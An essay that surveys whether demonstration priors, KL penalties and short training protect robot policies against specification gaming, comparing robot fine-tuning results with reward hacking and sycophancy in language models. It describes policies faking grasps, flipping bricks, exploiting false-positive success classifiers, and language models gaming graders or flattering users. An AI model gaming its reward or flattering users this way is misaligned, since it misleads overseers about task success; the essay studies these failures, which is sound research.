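# Do pretrained action priors and behavior constraints limit specification gaming in robot fine-tuning?

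## How robot policies are pretrained and then trained on rewards

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a robot controller built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network already trained to relate images to text. It maps camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", to robot actions. The policy usually learns first by imitating recorded demonstrations. More recently, laboratories have added a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the policy attempts tasks, a reward signal scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. In this stage, a policy can collect reward without doing the task, which is an old problem in reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about how much the imitation stage protects against it.

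### Learning from demonstrations

Demonstrations come in large pooled collections. Open X-Embodiment, for example, combines 22 robot datasets from 21 institutions and covers 527 skills, according to the survey *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Each demonstration is a sequence of observations, each paired with the action the demonstrator took. Pretraining adjusts the network to make the recorded action probable, given the observation and the instruction. The resulting distribution over actions is the pretrained action prior. When there is a cup on a table, a well-trained policy gives most of its probability to reaching for the cup and very little to sweeping it onto the floor.

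A policy's output format depends on its design. OpenVLA, a widely used open-source model, outputs actions as tokens, much as a language model outputs words. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of the training data into 256 equal bins for each dimension of the motor command, and assigns each bin a token. These tokens replace the 256 least-used entries in the vocabulary of the underlying language model. A command outside that range has no token of its own, so the format limits single movements, but it doesn't limit how the policy combines them into sequences.

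Other policies output continuous numbers. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the designs, of which diffusion and flow-matching decoders are the most relevant here. These decoders start from random noise and turn it, over several steps, into an action chunk, a short sequence of commands produced together. π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, uses both approaches, generating its higher-level decisions token by token and the low-level action chunk in parallel.

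A policy's output format affects how easily one can measure changes in the policy. With tokens, the probability of an action is a product of token probabilities that the network already computes. A diffusion decoder doesn't give an action's probability directly. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a diffusion decoder on drawer-opening and stacking tasks, therefore treated every denoising step as a decision with its own probability.

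Training on rewards after imitation is useful in practice because small deviations from the demonstrated path are known to accumulate and carry an imitating robot into situations that no demonstration covers. In the simulated pick-and-place task of Liu and colleagues, adding demonstrations stopped helping at around 16,000 trajectories. Reinforcement learning then reached about the same success rate in the training setting and did 42.6% better on unseen objects and tables.

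### One cycle of reinforcement learning

A training cycle consists of rolling out the policy, scoring the rollouts and updating the policy. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a typical version in *Large Reward Models*, starting from a π0.5 policy already trained on demonstrations.

Rolling out a policy means having it attempt the task, in this case in the ManiSkill3 simulator. The policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, so its attempts differ. Training can only reinforce behavior the policy has tried, so any new behavior, good or bad, must first arise from this sampling.

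Wu and colleagues scored the attempts with a vision-language model that takes a camera frame and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how far the task has progressed. They queried it every ten steps and reused the latest score between queries, since each query takes about a third of a second.

The update used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in this area. PPO compares the reward that followed each action with the reward a second network predicted from that situation. It then makes actions that did better than predicted more probable and the others less probable. PPO also clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability, a form of trust region that discourages large steps away from the previous version of the policy. Many small steps in the same direction can still take the policy far from its starting point.

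After 30 such iterations, or about 768,000 simulator steps, success rose from 55.6% to 58.9%. Training on the simulator's own reward gave 60.7%. These differences are small. The spread across evaluation seeds was two to three points, and each figure comes from a single trained policy.

### Where the reward comes from

All of these scores are proxy rewards, which stand in for the outcome the designers want. They commonly come from four sources, which fail in different ways.

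The cleanest reward comes from a success test inside a simulator, where the program knows the position of every object. Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it. Luo and colleagues required the middle drawer to open by at least 54 millimeters. Such a test makes no perceptual errors, but it checks only the conditions its author specified, so a robot that opens the middle drawer and also pulls open the one above it still passes. The simulator's physics can also be wrong. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, mention a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

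On a physical robot nobody has this perfect knowledge, and a common substitute is a success classifier, a network trained to decide from images whether the task is done. These classifiers typically err by reporting success when the task isn't done, and such false positives need not be random. Robometer, a learned reward model for robots, includes a success output of this kind, and its published training recipe ends an episode once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that the estimate passed this threshold on 73% of the real successes and 89% of the attempts that had opened the wrong drawer, so a policy trained on this signal is rewarded more reliably for opening the wrong drawer than for doing the task.

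General vision-language reward models are meant to score any task from images and an instruction. Wu and colleagues built three: one estimates progress, one judges completion, and one compares two frames and picks the one closer to the goal. The models needed no human labels because a frame's position in its video served as the measure of progress. A frame 70% of the way through a demonstration gets the label 0.7. These labels measure elapsed time, so they keep rising even when the demonstrator fumbles for a few seconds. Even against these labels, the progress model was often wrong. It picked the correct one of eleven values 13.9% of the time and came within 0.2 of it about half the time.

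*Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) also found off-the-shelf vision-language models unreliable on fine-grained progress. It plausibly attributes this to public robot videos, which mostly show robots succeeding, so the models have rarely encountered the particular ways in which a policy fails. Bad progress scores can make a policy worse, as physical experiments by Wu and colleagues show. They used progress scores to choose which of its own attempts a robot should imitate. With scores from a general model not specialized for robots, success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 60 trials to 11, but success at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 5 of 60 to 57. Their specialized model improved success on all four tasks they tried, so specialization helps, but I would not want to guess in advance which tasks a general model will score accurately.

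The fourth source replaces the simulator with a world model, which is a learned video predictor. Given the current image and a planned sequence of actions, the world model generates a video of what would happen, and a judge scores that video. Errors in the prediction add to errors in the judgment. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting Imagined Futures* that an apparent success in the imagined video can correspond to an unstable grasp, a collision or the wrong object in real execution. Their reward model had to pick the best of five candidate action sequences, with the true ranking computed from actual executions in a simulator. It picked correctly 50.5% of the time from recordings of those executions, but only 33.1% of the time from imagined videos, barely more than the 30.0% it reached with no video.

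### What counts as specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Language-model researchers mostly call it reward hacking. An exploit is a particular behavior by which a policy games its specification. People arguing about robots tend to conflate three different things under these terms.

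The classic case of specification gaming is the degenerate exploit, which hardly resembles an attempt at the task. In two well-known examples from 2017, the agent learned without demonstrations.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on a reward learned from people. A person watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose the better one, a network learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on the network's predictions. The agents in this project started out acting randomly. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The developers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene to help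 the evaluators judge depth. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would probably not have helped, because the evaluators could not tell from there whether the robot was grasping the object.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, since random motion practically never produces one, so they added smaller rewards along the way, including one for lifting the brick. In one version, they calculated the lifting reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent flipped the brick over instead of grasping it. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down. Popov and colleagues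 list the flip among several failures they encountered while designing the reward, but do not report how often it occurred.

Opening the wrong drawer is an example of what Luo and colleagues call a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the instructed action on an object that the instruction did not name, and the requested task fails. The movement is competent and looks much like a demonstration. This is an ordinary mistake, but it becomes specification gaming if it earns reward, because training then encourages the policy to repeat it.

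Finally, designers are happy to accept some solutions they didn't plan. If the goal is to get a can to a marked spot, pushing it there may be as good as lifting it, but perhaps not if the can is full and open, since it could spill. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum with gaming and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. Their example of a welcome surprise is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol.

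The apparent frequency of gaming in robots depends a good deal on this sorting. Counting only cases like the flipped brick gives a lower figure than also counting cases like the wrong drawer, and counting every unplanned solution overstates how common gaming is.

### Measuring and limiting departure from the starting policy

Most proposals for keeping a policy honest during reward training rely on keeping it close to where it began. They need a measure of distance, and the usual one is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Take a fixed copy of the starting policy as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For an observation $o$ and instruction $\ell$, the divergence of the trained policy $\pi$ from it is

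$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a \mid o, \ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, \ell)}\right].$$

The divergence is the average, over actions sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each action is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the reference policy takes some action one time in a hundred and the trained policy always takes it, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. If the action started at one in a million, the divergence is about 13.8 nats. The divergence is infinite if the trained policy can take an action that the reference policy never could.

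A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the reward, so that training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $R$ is the proxy reward of an episode and the divergence now covers the whole episode. The coefficient $\beta$ works as a price per nat. A large enough reward can pay it, and the best policy under the penalty is a reweighted version of the reference policy.

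The behavior-cloning term takes another route and keeps the imitation loss running during reward training:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{RL}} - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid o, \ell)\right].$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss, $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of demonstrations and $\lambda$ sets the weight. The expectation is the same imitation objective that Kong and colleagues use without a reinforcement-learning loss to train on selected trajectories. Developers normally compute a KL penalty on the situations that the policy being trained reaches, whereas the behavior-cloning term applies to situations in the demonstrations. If the robot reaches a situation absent from the demonstrations, the behavior-cloning term constrains it only indirectly, through the network's generalization. Robots do reach such situations during this kind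 of training. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning covered a broader workspace and more gripper orientations than imitation did.

### The question and the two positions

There are two positions on whether a policy will learn to exploit errors in its reward if it starts from demonstrations, is penalized for departing from them, and trains on the reward only briefly. The first is that it mostly will not. On this view, the agents that faked a grasp and flipped a brick did so because they had no prior idea of how to handle an object, and a flip was perhaps easier to stumble on than a grasp. A pretrained policy already reaches and grasps, and it seldom tries anything bizarre, so it is seldom rewarded for doing so. The penalty also discourages the policy from drifting away from the demonstrations, and training stops before a rare exploit can become common. The second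 position is based on language models, which also began by imitating human data and trained under a KL penalty that tied them to their starting model, but learned reward hacking anyway. On this view, a prior and a penalty change which exploits a policy finds and how soon, and robots with better exploration and longer training should be expected to learn reward hacking too.

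## The case that pretraining and constraints prevent specification gaming

Robotics papers rarely argue at length that demonstrations protect against specification gaming. More often they mention it in a sentence or two while justifying a design choice. Put together, these remarks amount to an argument with four premises:

1. A policy that starts from demonstrations samples actions close to those demonstrations.
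2. Degenerate exploits lie far from the demonstrations.
3. A penalty on departing from the demonstrations makes that distance costly.
4. Training stops before the policy has covered the distance.

The premises partly compensate for each other. If the policy finds an exploit despite its demonstrations, the penalty may keep it from spreading, and if the penalty is too weak, training may end before the exploit becomes common. If the second premise fails, the other three can't compensate, because they only limit how far the policy moves from its pretrained behavior, which doesn't help against an exploit that looks like a demonstration.

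### What the premises need in order to hold

Sun and Song (2026) base their method in *From Prior to Pro* on the first premise. They argue that open-ended exploration takes too much robot time, so reinforcement learning should start from a policy whose behavior is already physically plausible and make the successful variants of that behavior more frequent. Their method, DICE-RL, freezes a pretrained diffusion or flow-matching policy and trains a small second network that adds a correction to each action chunk. The robot explores mainly through the random noise from which the frozen policy generates its actions, so an unusual attempt tends to be a variation on a demonstration, such as reaching for a cup from a different side.

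Pretraining can prevent specification gaming only if the robot is in situations that resemble the demonstrations, because elsewhere the policy's output can be almost anything. Fine-tuning also has to keep sampling the way pretraining did. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that leaves the pretrained diffusion policy's weights unchanged and trains a network to choose its input noise. A diffusion policy reproduces the demonstrators' distribution of actions only when its noise comes from a standard Gaussian, so the actions need not match that distribution when a trained network picks the noise. The method probably still leaves less freedom than full retraining does. *VLAW* (2026) suggests that searching only over the noise of π0.5 limits what the policy can express.

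The second premise rests on the view that learned rewards fail because a reward model should be accurate only on data like its training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that if a language model takes only actions that the original behavior supports, the reward model never has to score unfamiliar output, so extrapolation errors cannot mislead training. *FM-IRL* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a reward learned from expert demonstrations. Such a reward can mislead the policy in unseen states, so the method also pulls the policy toward actions that a generative model of the expert would take.

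These arguments assume that the reward is most accurate near the demonstrations. That is reasonable for a reward model trained on those demonstrations or on the starting policy's attempts. An off-the-shelf vision-language model was trained on neither, so there is no reason to expect it to be more accurate near them. Even a model specialized for robots can make systematic errors on competent behavior, as with the success classifier that was more likely to accept the wrong drawer than the right one.

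The third premise requires, first of all, that the training method include a penalty. Developers of language models adopted the KL penalty partly to prevent reward hacking, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits it. The penalty also has to outweigh what the exploit earns. DICE-RL shows how delicate this can be. Its correction network minimizes

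$$\mathbb{E}\left[-Q(s,\, a_{\text{pre}} + \Delta) + \beta \lVert \Delta \rVert^2\right],$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ is the frozen policy's proposal in situation $s$, $\Delta$ is the correction, and $Q$ is the critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. The second term penalizes large corrections. Applied everywhere, it would also suppress good ones, so Sun and Song switch it off when two conditions hold. The critic must rate the corrected action at least as high as the original, and its rating must stay slightly below an estimate based on rewards the robot has actually collected.

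The second condition keeps the policy from optimizing toward the critic's overestimates, but it doesn't protect against a wrong reward. A robot that exploits its reward does collect it, so both conditions can hold, and the penalty then switches off for the exploit. Sun and Song had little reason to worry about this because they trained on a sparse success signal, but it would be a concern for anyone who combined their method with a learned reward.

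The penalty must also use a distance measure that rises when the policy exploits the reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a language-model experiment in which the hacking rate stayed above 96% in every variant that combined imitation, reward training and a KL penalty. According to the paper, the penalty did not prevent hacking because the hacked outputs reused many tokens and local patterns of the imitation-trained model, which kept the divergence per token low. The robot equivalent would be a series of ordinary reaches and grasps that ends at the wrong object.

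Some methods build a preference for demonstrated behavior into the reward. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) learns a reward from demonstrations, designed so that the pretrained policy is optimal for it at the start. Departing from that policy therefore earns no extra reward at first. The stated purpose is to avoid the drop in performance that often comes early in reward training, but this design should also reduce the incentive for early exploits. With this method, π0.5 reached at least 90% success on five of six manipulation tasks.

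On the fourth premise, training on physical robots can be very short. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, used an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data to fine-tune VLA policies until they succeeded in 30 of 30 trials on every task evaluated, including plugging in a string of lights and shooting a pool ball into a pocket. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement* needed less than half an hour on its physical task. If an attempt lasts fifteen seconds, 19 minutes allows fewer than eighty attempts, so a behavior that the policy produces once in ten thousand episodes will probably never occur.

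A short fine-tuning budget helps only if the policy learns the task faster than it learns the exploit. Someone also has to base the decision to stop on something other than the reward, because the reward rises whether the policy is learning the task or the exploit.

### RoboFuME

Yang, Mark and colleagues (2023) made an unusually direct version of the claim in *Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy* and tested their system on physical robots. The system, RoboFuME, predates most VLA policies and uses a much smaller network, but it has the parts the argument calls for.

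Pretraining used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data without acting. For each task, the data consisted of about 1,000 trajectories from an existing robot dataset, 50 demonstrations of the new task and 50 demonstrations of undoing it. A behavior-cloning term, weighted to be about as large as the reinforcement-learning loss, kept the policy close to the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues used the same weight when they later trained the policy on the robot.

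The reward came from MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model that the researchers fine-tuned as a success classifier. The model received a camera image and a question, such as whether the cabbage was in the sink, and the robot got a reward if the model assigned a higher probability to "yes" than to "no". To train it, they labeled the last three states of every demonstration as successes and all earlier states as failures, and added fewer than 20 trajectories of failed attempts.

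A robot arm then practiced for 30,000 steps, or two to four hours, alternating between doing the task and undoing it. An attempt ended when the classifier labeled it a success or after 150 steps. People occasionally reset the scene.

Yang and colleagues write that behavior got worse over the course of training without the behavior-cloning term, and that staying close to the demonstrations made the policy less likely to exploit false positives from the classifier. Their results on the five tasks were as follows:

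| Task | Success before fine-tuning | Success after 30,000 steps | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a cube with a cloth | 60% | 80% | 6.3% | 15.3% |
| Folding a cloth | 70% | 85% | 1.2% | 92.0% |
| Moving a pot to a rack | 35% | 55% | 6.1% | 24.3% |
| Putting a lid on a pot | 40% | 95% | not reported | not reported |
| Sweeping candies | 47% | 66% | not reported | not reported |

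The candy figures are the share of candies that ended up in the right area. The other figures are success rates over 20 trials, so the gain on most of these tasks is three or four extra successes and could be luck. Across all four tasks, though, successes rose from 41 of 80 to 63 of 80, which is hard to attribute to luck.

The classifier's low false-positive rates are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues take them as a sign that the policy hardly exploited the reward. But the false-positive rate is the share of unsuccessful states that the classifier labeled as successes, and unsuccessful states were far more common than successful ones, so even a low rate could leave many of the "success" labels wrong. Precision, the share of "success" labels that were correct, is more relevant for a policy that learns from those labels.

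The reported rates imply that only about 6% of the states in the cloth-covering task were real successes. For every 1,000 states, the classifier correctly labeled 11 of about 58 successes and mislabeled about 59 of the other 942 states as successes, so roughly five of every six rewards were mistakes. On the pot-moving task, about three of every four rewards were mistakes. Only the cloth-folding task had mostly correct rewards, partly because around a quarter of its states were real successes.

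This doesn't prove that the policy exploited the classifier. If it had, the share of false rewards should have grown during training, but Yang and colleagues report only one figure per task for the whole run. Success rates also rose on both tasks where most rewards were false, so something kept the policy on task despite the errors, which supports the first position.

The behavior-cloning term may have done this, but so may the demonstrations, which stayed in the training data throughout. Many false positives may also have occurred just short of success, for instance when the cloth covered most of the cube, and rewarding those states would still push the policy in the right direction. Training without the behavior-cloning term and measuring both false rewards and real successes would help separate these explanations. The paper compares several learning algorithms and reward functions, but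 it describes the effect of removing the term only in words, without numbers.

One of those comparisons counts against the idea that pretraining is enough. In a simulated task of sorting a vase into the correct bin, Yang and colleagues replaced their classifier with VIP, a reward based on how similar the camera image is to an image of the goal. The policy failed to learn the task, and they observed it exploiting VIP's false positives. With their own classifier, they concluded that offline pretraining limited exploitation enough. The protection from pretraining therefore seems to depend a good deal on how wrong the reward is.

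In more recent experiments, VLA policies also improved despite imperfect rewards, but the gains were small. The π0.5 policy that Wu and colleagues trained on progress scores improved by about three points. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) started from a VLA policy fine-tuned on demonstrations and trained it on uncorrected progress scores from Robometer, which raised success by 1.8 points. Combining these scores with the simulator's true success signal and correcting for their errors raised it by 3.8 points.

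Neither policy collapsed, which is what the first position would predict. But a policy that has barely learned from its reward has also had little opportunity to learn an exploit, so these results are weak evidence either way.

### Varying the strength of the penalty

If a penalty prevents gaming, weakening it should bring the gaming back. Few robot experiments vary the penalty and also measure the outcome the designers wanted. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) did both in simulation, with a diffusion policy pretrained on human demonstrations.

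In their main example, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. After pretraining, the researchers added a preference that the tip of the robot stay out of one region of the workspace, and learned a reward for it from 1,024 human comparisons between positions. The reward didn't cover moving the block, so only a KL penalty toward the pretrained policy remained to preserve the original task. They penalized an upper bound on the divergence, the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, rather than the exact value.

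The policy barely changed with a large penalty, while with a small one it followed the new preference but became much worse at pushing the block to the target. In the main results, the share of attempts that stayed out of the region rose from 0 to 100%, while success at the original task fell from 98% to 90%. (The text describes the first figure as the share that entered the region, which must be a slip.) The average attempt took 120 steps, up from 58, because the robot had to go around the region.

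The result with the small penalty is a mild case of specification gaming. The reward was accurate for what it covered but omitted the rest, so the policy had no false positives to exploit. A penalty that keeps the policy from forgetting a task might do less against a reward that gives credit for the wrong behavior.

The reward model's design may also have helped. Chen and colleagues trained it on positions from the pretrained policy's attempts, and the predicted reward stayed near zero in places that policy had never visited. The policy then gains little predicted reward by visiting unfamiliar places, as long as familiar ones offer more than zero.

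Chen and colleagues also tested two preferences for stacking blocks: centering the upper block and aligning its edges with the lower block. Both preferences agreed with the goal of the task, and success rose from 88% to 92% and 96%. They call the effect of the penalty weight on these tasks "more complex", so the clear pattern comes from a single simulated task.

Similar trade-offs appear outside robotics. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a language model that learned to exploit the grader of its coding tasks, with a hacking rate of up to 49.8%. A strong KL penalty reduced the rate to zero, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's, so the penalty had also prevented most of the useful learning. *GARDO* (2025) found that KL penalties reduce reward hacking in image generators but slow learning, because the reference model is usually not very good.

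Robot developers face the same problem. They train on rewards because the pretrained policy fails too often, and a penalty strong enough to rule out every exploit may also preserve those failures. A moderate penalty does not guarantee that the policy keeps its earlier abilities, either. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends testing directly for lost abilities.

### A policy that collected reward without succeeding

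*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample. A simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, an off-the-shelf vision-language model was used to check whether the task was complete, based on frames from the attempt so far. The policy's reward from this model rose during training, but the policy never completed the task in any of five runs.

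Whether this counts against the argument depends on how the policy used demonstrations. Gumbsch and colleagues trained it with the method from *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh, 2023), which uses two policies. One is trained to imitate the demonstrations and then stays fixed, while the other, a separate network, learns from rewards. At every step, both propose an action, and the robot carries out the one the critic rates higher. The demonstrations also go into the replay buffer, the store of experience from which the second policy and the critic learn.

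Early attempts therefore tend to follow the demonstrations, but nothing keeps the second policy near them later. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the imitation policy never enters the loss that trains the second policy. Hu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it removes the need to tune the weight of an imitation term. But it also means the robot will choose an exploit once the critic rates it higher than the imitation policy's suggestion.

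The policy had help from demonstrations but didn't start as a copy of the imitation policy, so the first premise held only partly. The third premise didn't hold, because the policy trained without a penalty. The experiment is good evidence that access to demonstrations isn't enough to prevent specification gaming when the reward is bad. It doesn't show whether a behavior-cloning term like RoboFuME's would have prevented the failure.

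There is some reason to doubt that it would have. Gumbsch and colleagues also ran the judge on clips of successful demonstrations of the nut task, cut off at different points. The judge reported success in 5.3% of the clips that ended before the nut was on the peg, but in only 0.6% of those that ended after. In a task of moving a can, it wrongly reported success in 26.1% of the unfinished clips, often as early as when the robot picked up the can.

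These errors lie on the demonstrated path, contrary to the second premise. If the rates on the nut task carried over to training, a policy that followed the demonstrations most of the way and then stopped would have earned more reward than one that finished. A penalty on distance would do little to prevent that. However, the reward curves don't show what the policy physically did, and it may have found a behavior quite unlike the demonstrations.

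Gumbsch and colleagues responded by repairing the reward and left the policy unconstrained. A second vision-language model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions and kept the version that scored best on the demonstration clips, where the score depended almost entirely on avoiding false positives. For the nut task, the final instructions produced no false positives on these clips, but the judge detected only 14.9% of the real successes. This was apparently good enough, since the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% in simulation in further experiments where the judge scored only the end of each episode.

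A physical arm also learned to put a lid on a pot, using another algorithm that draws half of each training batch from demonstrations. With the original instructions, the judge often reported success too early. After about 100 episodes, the policy trained with the rewritten instructions had a 20% higher success rate than the one trained with the originals, and it did about as well as a policy trained on a hand-written success test.

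## The case against, from language models trained with a KL penalty

The opposing argument, by analogy, is that robot developers should expect specification gaming because language models learned to game their rewards despite having the same safeguards.

This argument only works if the models that gamed their rewards were trained with a KL penalty, and often they were not. Developers who trained language models on human preferences generally used one, but many who trained models for reasoning and coding in 2025 and 2026 did not. Reward hacking by a model trained without a penalty doesn't show whether a penalty works.

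### Training on human preferences

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual steps for training a language model. The model first learns to continue text from a very large collection. It then learns to imitate example answers to requests, much as a robot learns to imitate demonstrations. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

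According to Lambert, most implementations of this last stage still include a KL penalty as of 2026. The reference model is usually the one that has just been trained to imitate the example answers.

One exploit Lambert mentions is repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the score, a rough counterpart of flipping the brick. Another is writing long, confident answers that are no more helpful. I expect a KL penalty to work much better against the repeated tokens than against the confident answers, because the reference model already sometimes writes confidently.

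### How quality changes as a model leaves its starting point

The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The models are old and small by current standards, but the design is still useful because it makes the gap between proxy reward and real quality easy to measure.

Asking people to judge every answer during training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels to serve as proxies. They started with a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, that had already been trained on human-written demonstrations. They optimized it only for a proxy's score while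 tracking the gold score.

They optimized with PPO, the algorithm common in robotics, and with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In one example of how this goes wrong, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it picked a statement that a tornado is a swirling cloud of air, which got a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34.

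Picking the best of n answers produces a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats from the starting model, or 1.4 nats for ten answers and 3.6 for a hundred. A weak proxy can therefore give nonsense the highest score quite close to the starting model. Results on single questions are noisy, though. Out of 30,000 answers, the one with the highest score from the same proxy was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

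Averaged over many questions, the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to this pattern, using the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model as the distance $d$:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a' - b' d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and the coefficients depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

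For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. A model therefore loses the whole improvement if it trains past the peak until its divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the peak came later and was higher. More training data for the proxy also helped.

Gao and colleagues point out that the formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite. Brief robot fine-tuning may well take place in that region, so the formula shouldn't be used to predict how a lightly trained robot policy will behave.

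The proxies were trained on answers the policy itself had written, so they should have been most accurate near the starting policy. Even in this favorable case for the claim that pretraining protects a policy, the gold score eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that no longer resembled the proxy's training data, an error that staying close to the starting policy should limit. But they attribute another part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to noise in the proxy, which distorts the policy's training from the beginning.

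Second, a better starting model did not reduce the problem. A policy with 6 billion parameters began with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly as large. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that a stronger prior makes a policy less likely to exploit its reward.

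### What the penalty added

Almost all of these reinforcement-learning runs used a KL penalty of zero. The curve of rising and then falling quality therefore shows what can happen to a pretrained model without a penalty, and is not evidence that a penalty fails.

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in one experiment, in which the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. A larger penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, but at any divergence from that model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They conclude that the penalty acted like early stopping.

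This result partly supports using a penalty, since a large enough one can keep a policy from moving past the point where quality peaks. But stopping the run at that point would have worked equally well. In the case for pretraining, the penalty and short training count as separate safeguards, but in this experiment they were effectively the same one. Choosing the right penalty also requires knowing where quality peaks, which can't be determined from the proxy reward.

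At a given divergence, a penalized policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one but the same gold score, so the penalty made the proxy more misleading. A plausible explanation is that, because the penalty grows with divergence, training favors the changes that raise the proxy score most per nat, whether or not they are real improvements.

Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings for PPO and warn that their finding on the KL penalty could be particularly sensitive to such settings. PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty did, and they don't know why.

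Later work has not settled the question. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, though training may take more steps. This contradicts the experiment, and he gives no measurement to support it. I give more weight to the experiment, but it is a single setup from 2022.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also provides evidence. It trains a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss function comes from the same objective of reward minus a KL penalty, so the penalty is built in. According to Lambert, such methods are still prone to overoptimization, although they make the trade-off between reward and divergence easier to manage.

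Other researchers have tried to make the reward harder to exploit. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train the policy so that it doesn't fall far short of the best policy under any reward function close to the learned one. Their algorithm has no explicit KL penalty. It reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

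A more pessimistic method, which maximizes the reward under the worst of the plausible functions, reached only 0.79. Excessive caution therefore hurt performance more than overoptimization did, at least when each method was judged at its best point. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that penalties can help but can also suppress valuable improvements. But their comparison changes the training objective, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty.

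### Sycophancy

The clearest argument that gaming can survive a KL penalty concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Lambert gives an example from April 2025, when a user told GPT-4o that they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model responded with admiration. Lambert doesn't say whether OpenAI trained that version with a penalty, so the incident can't show whether penalties prevent gaming.

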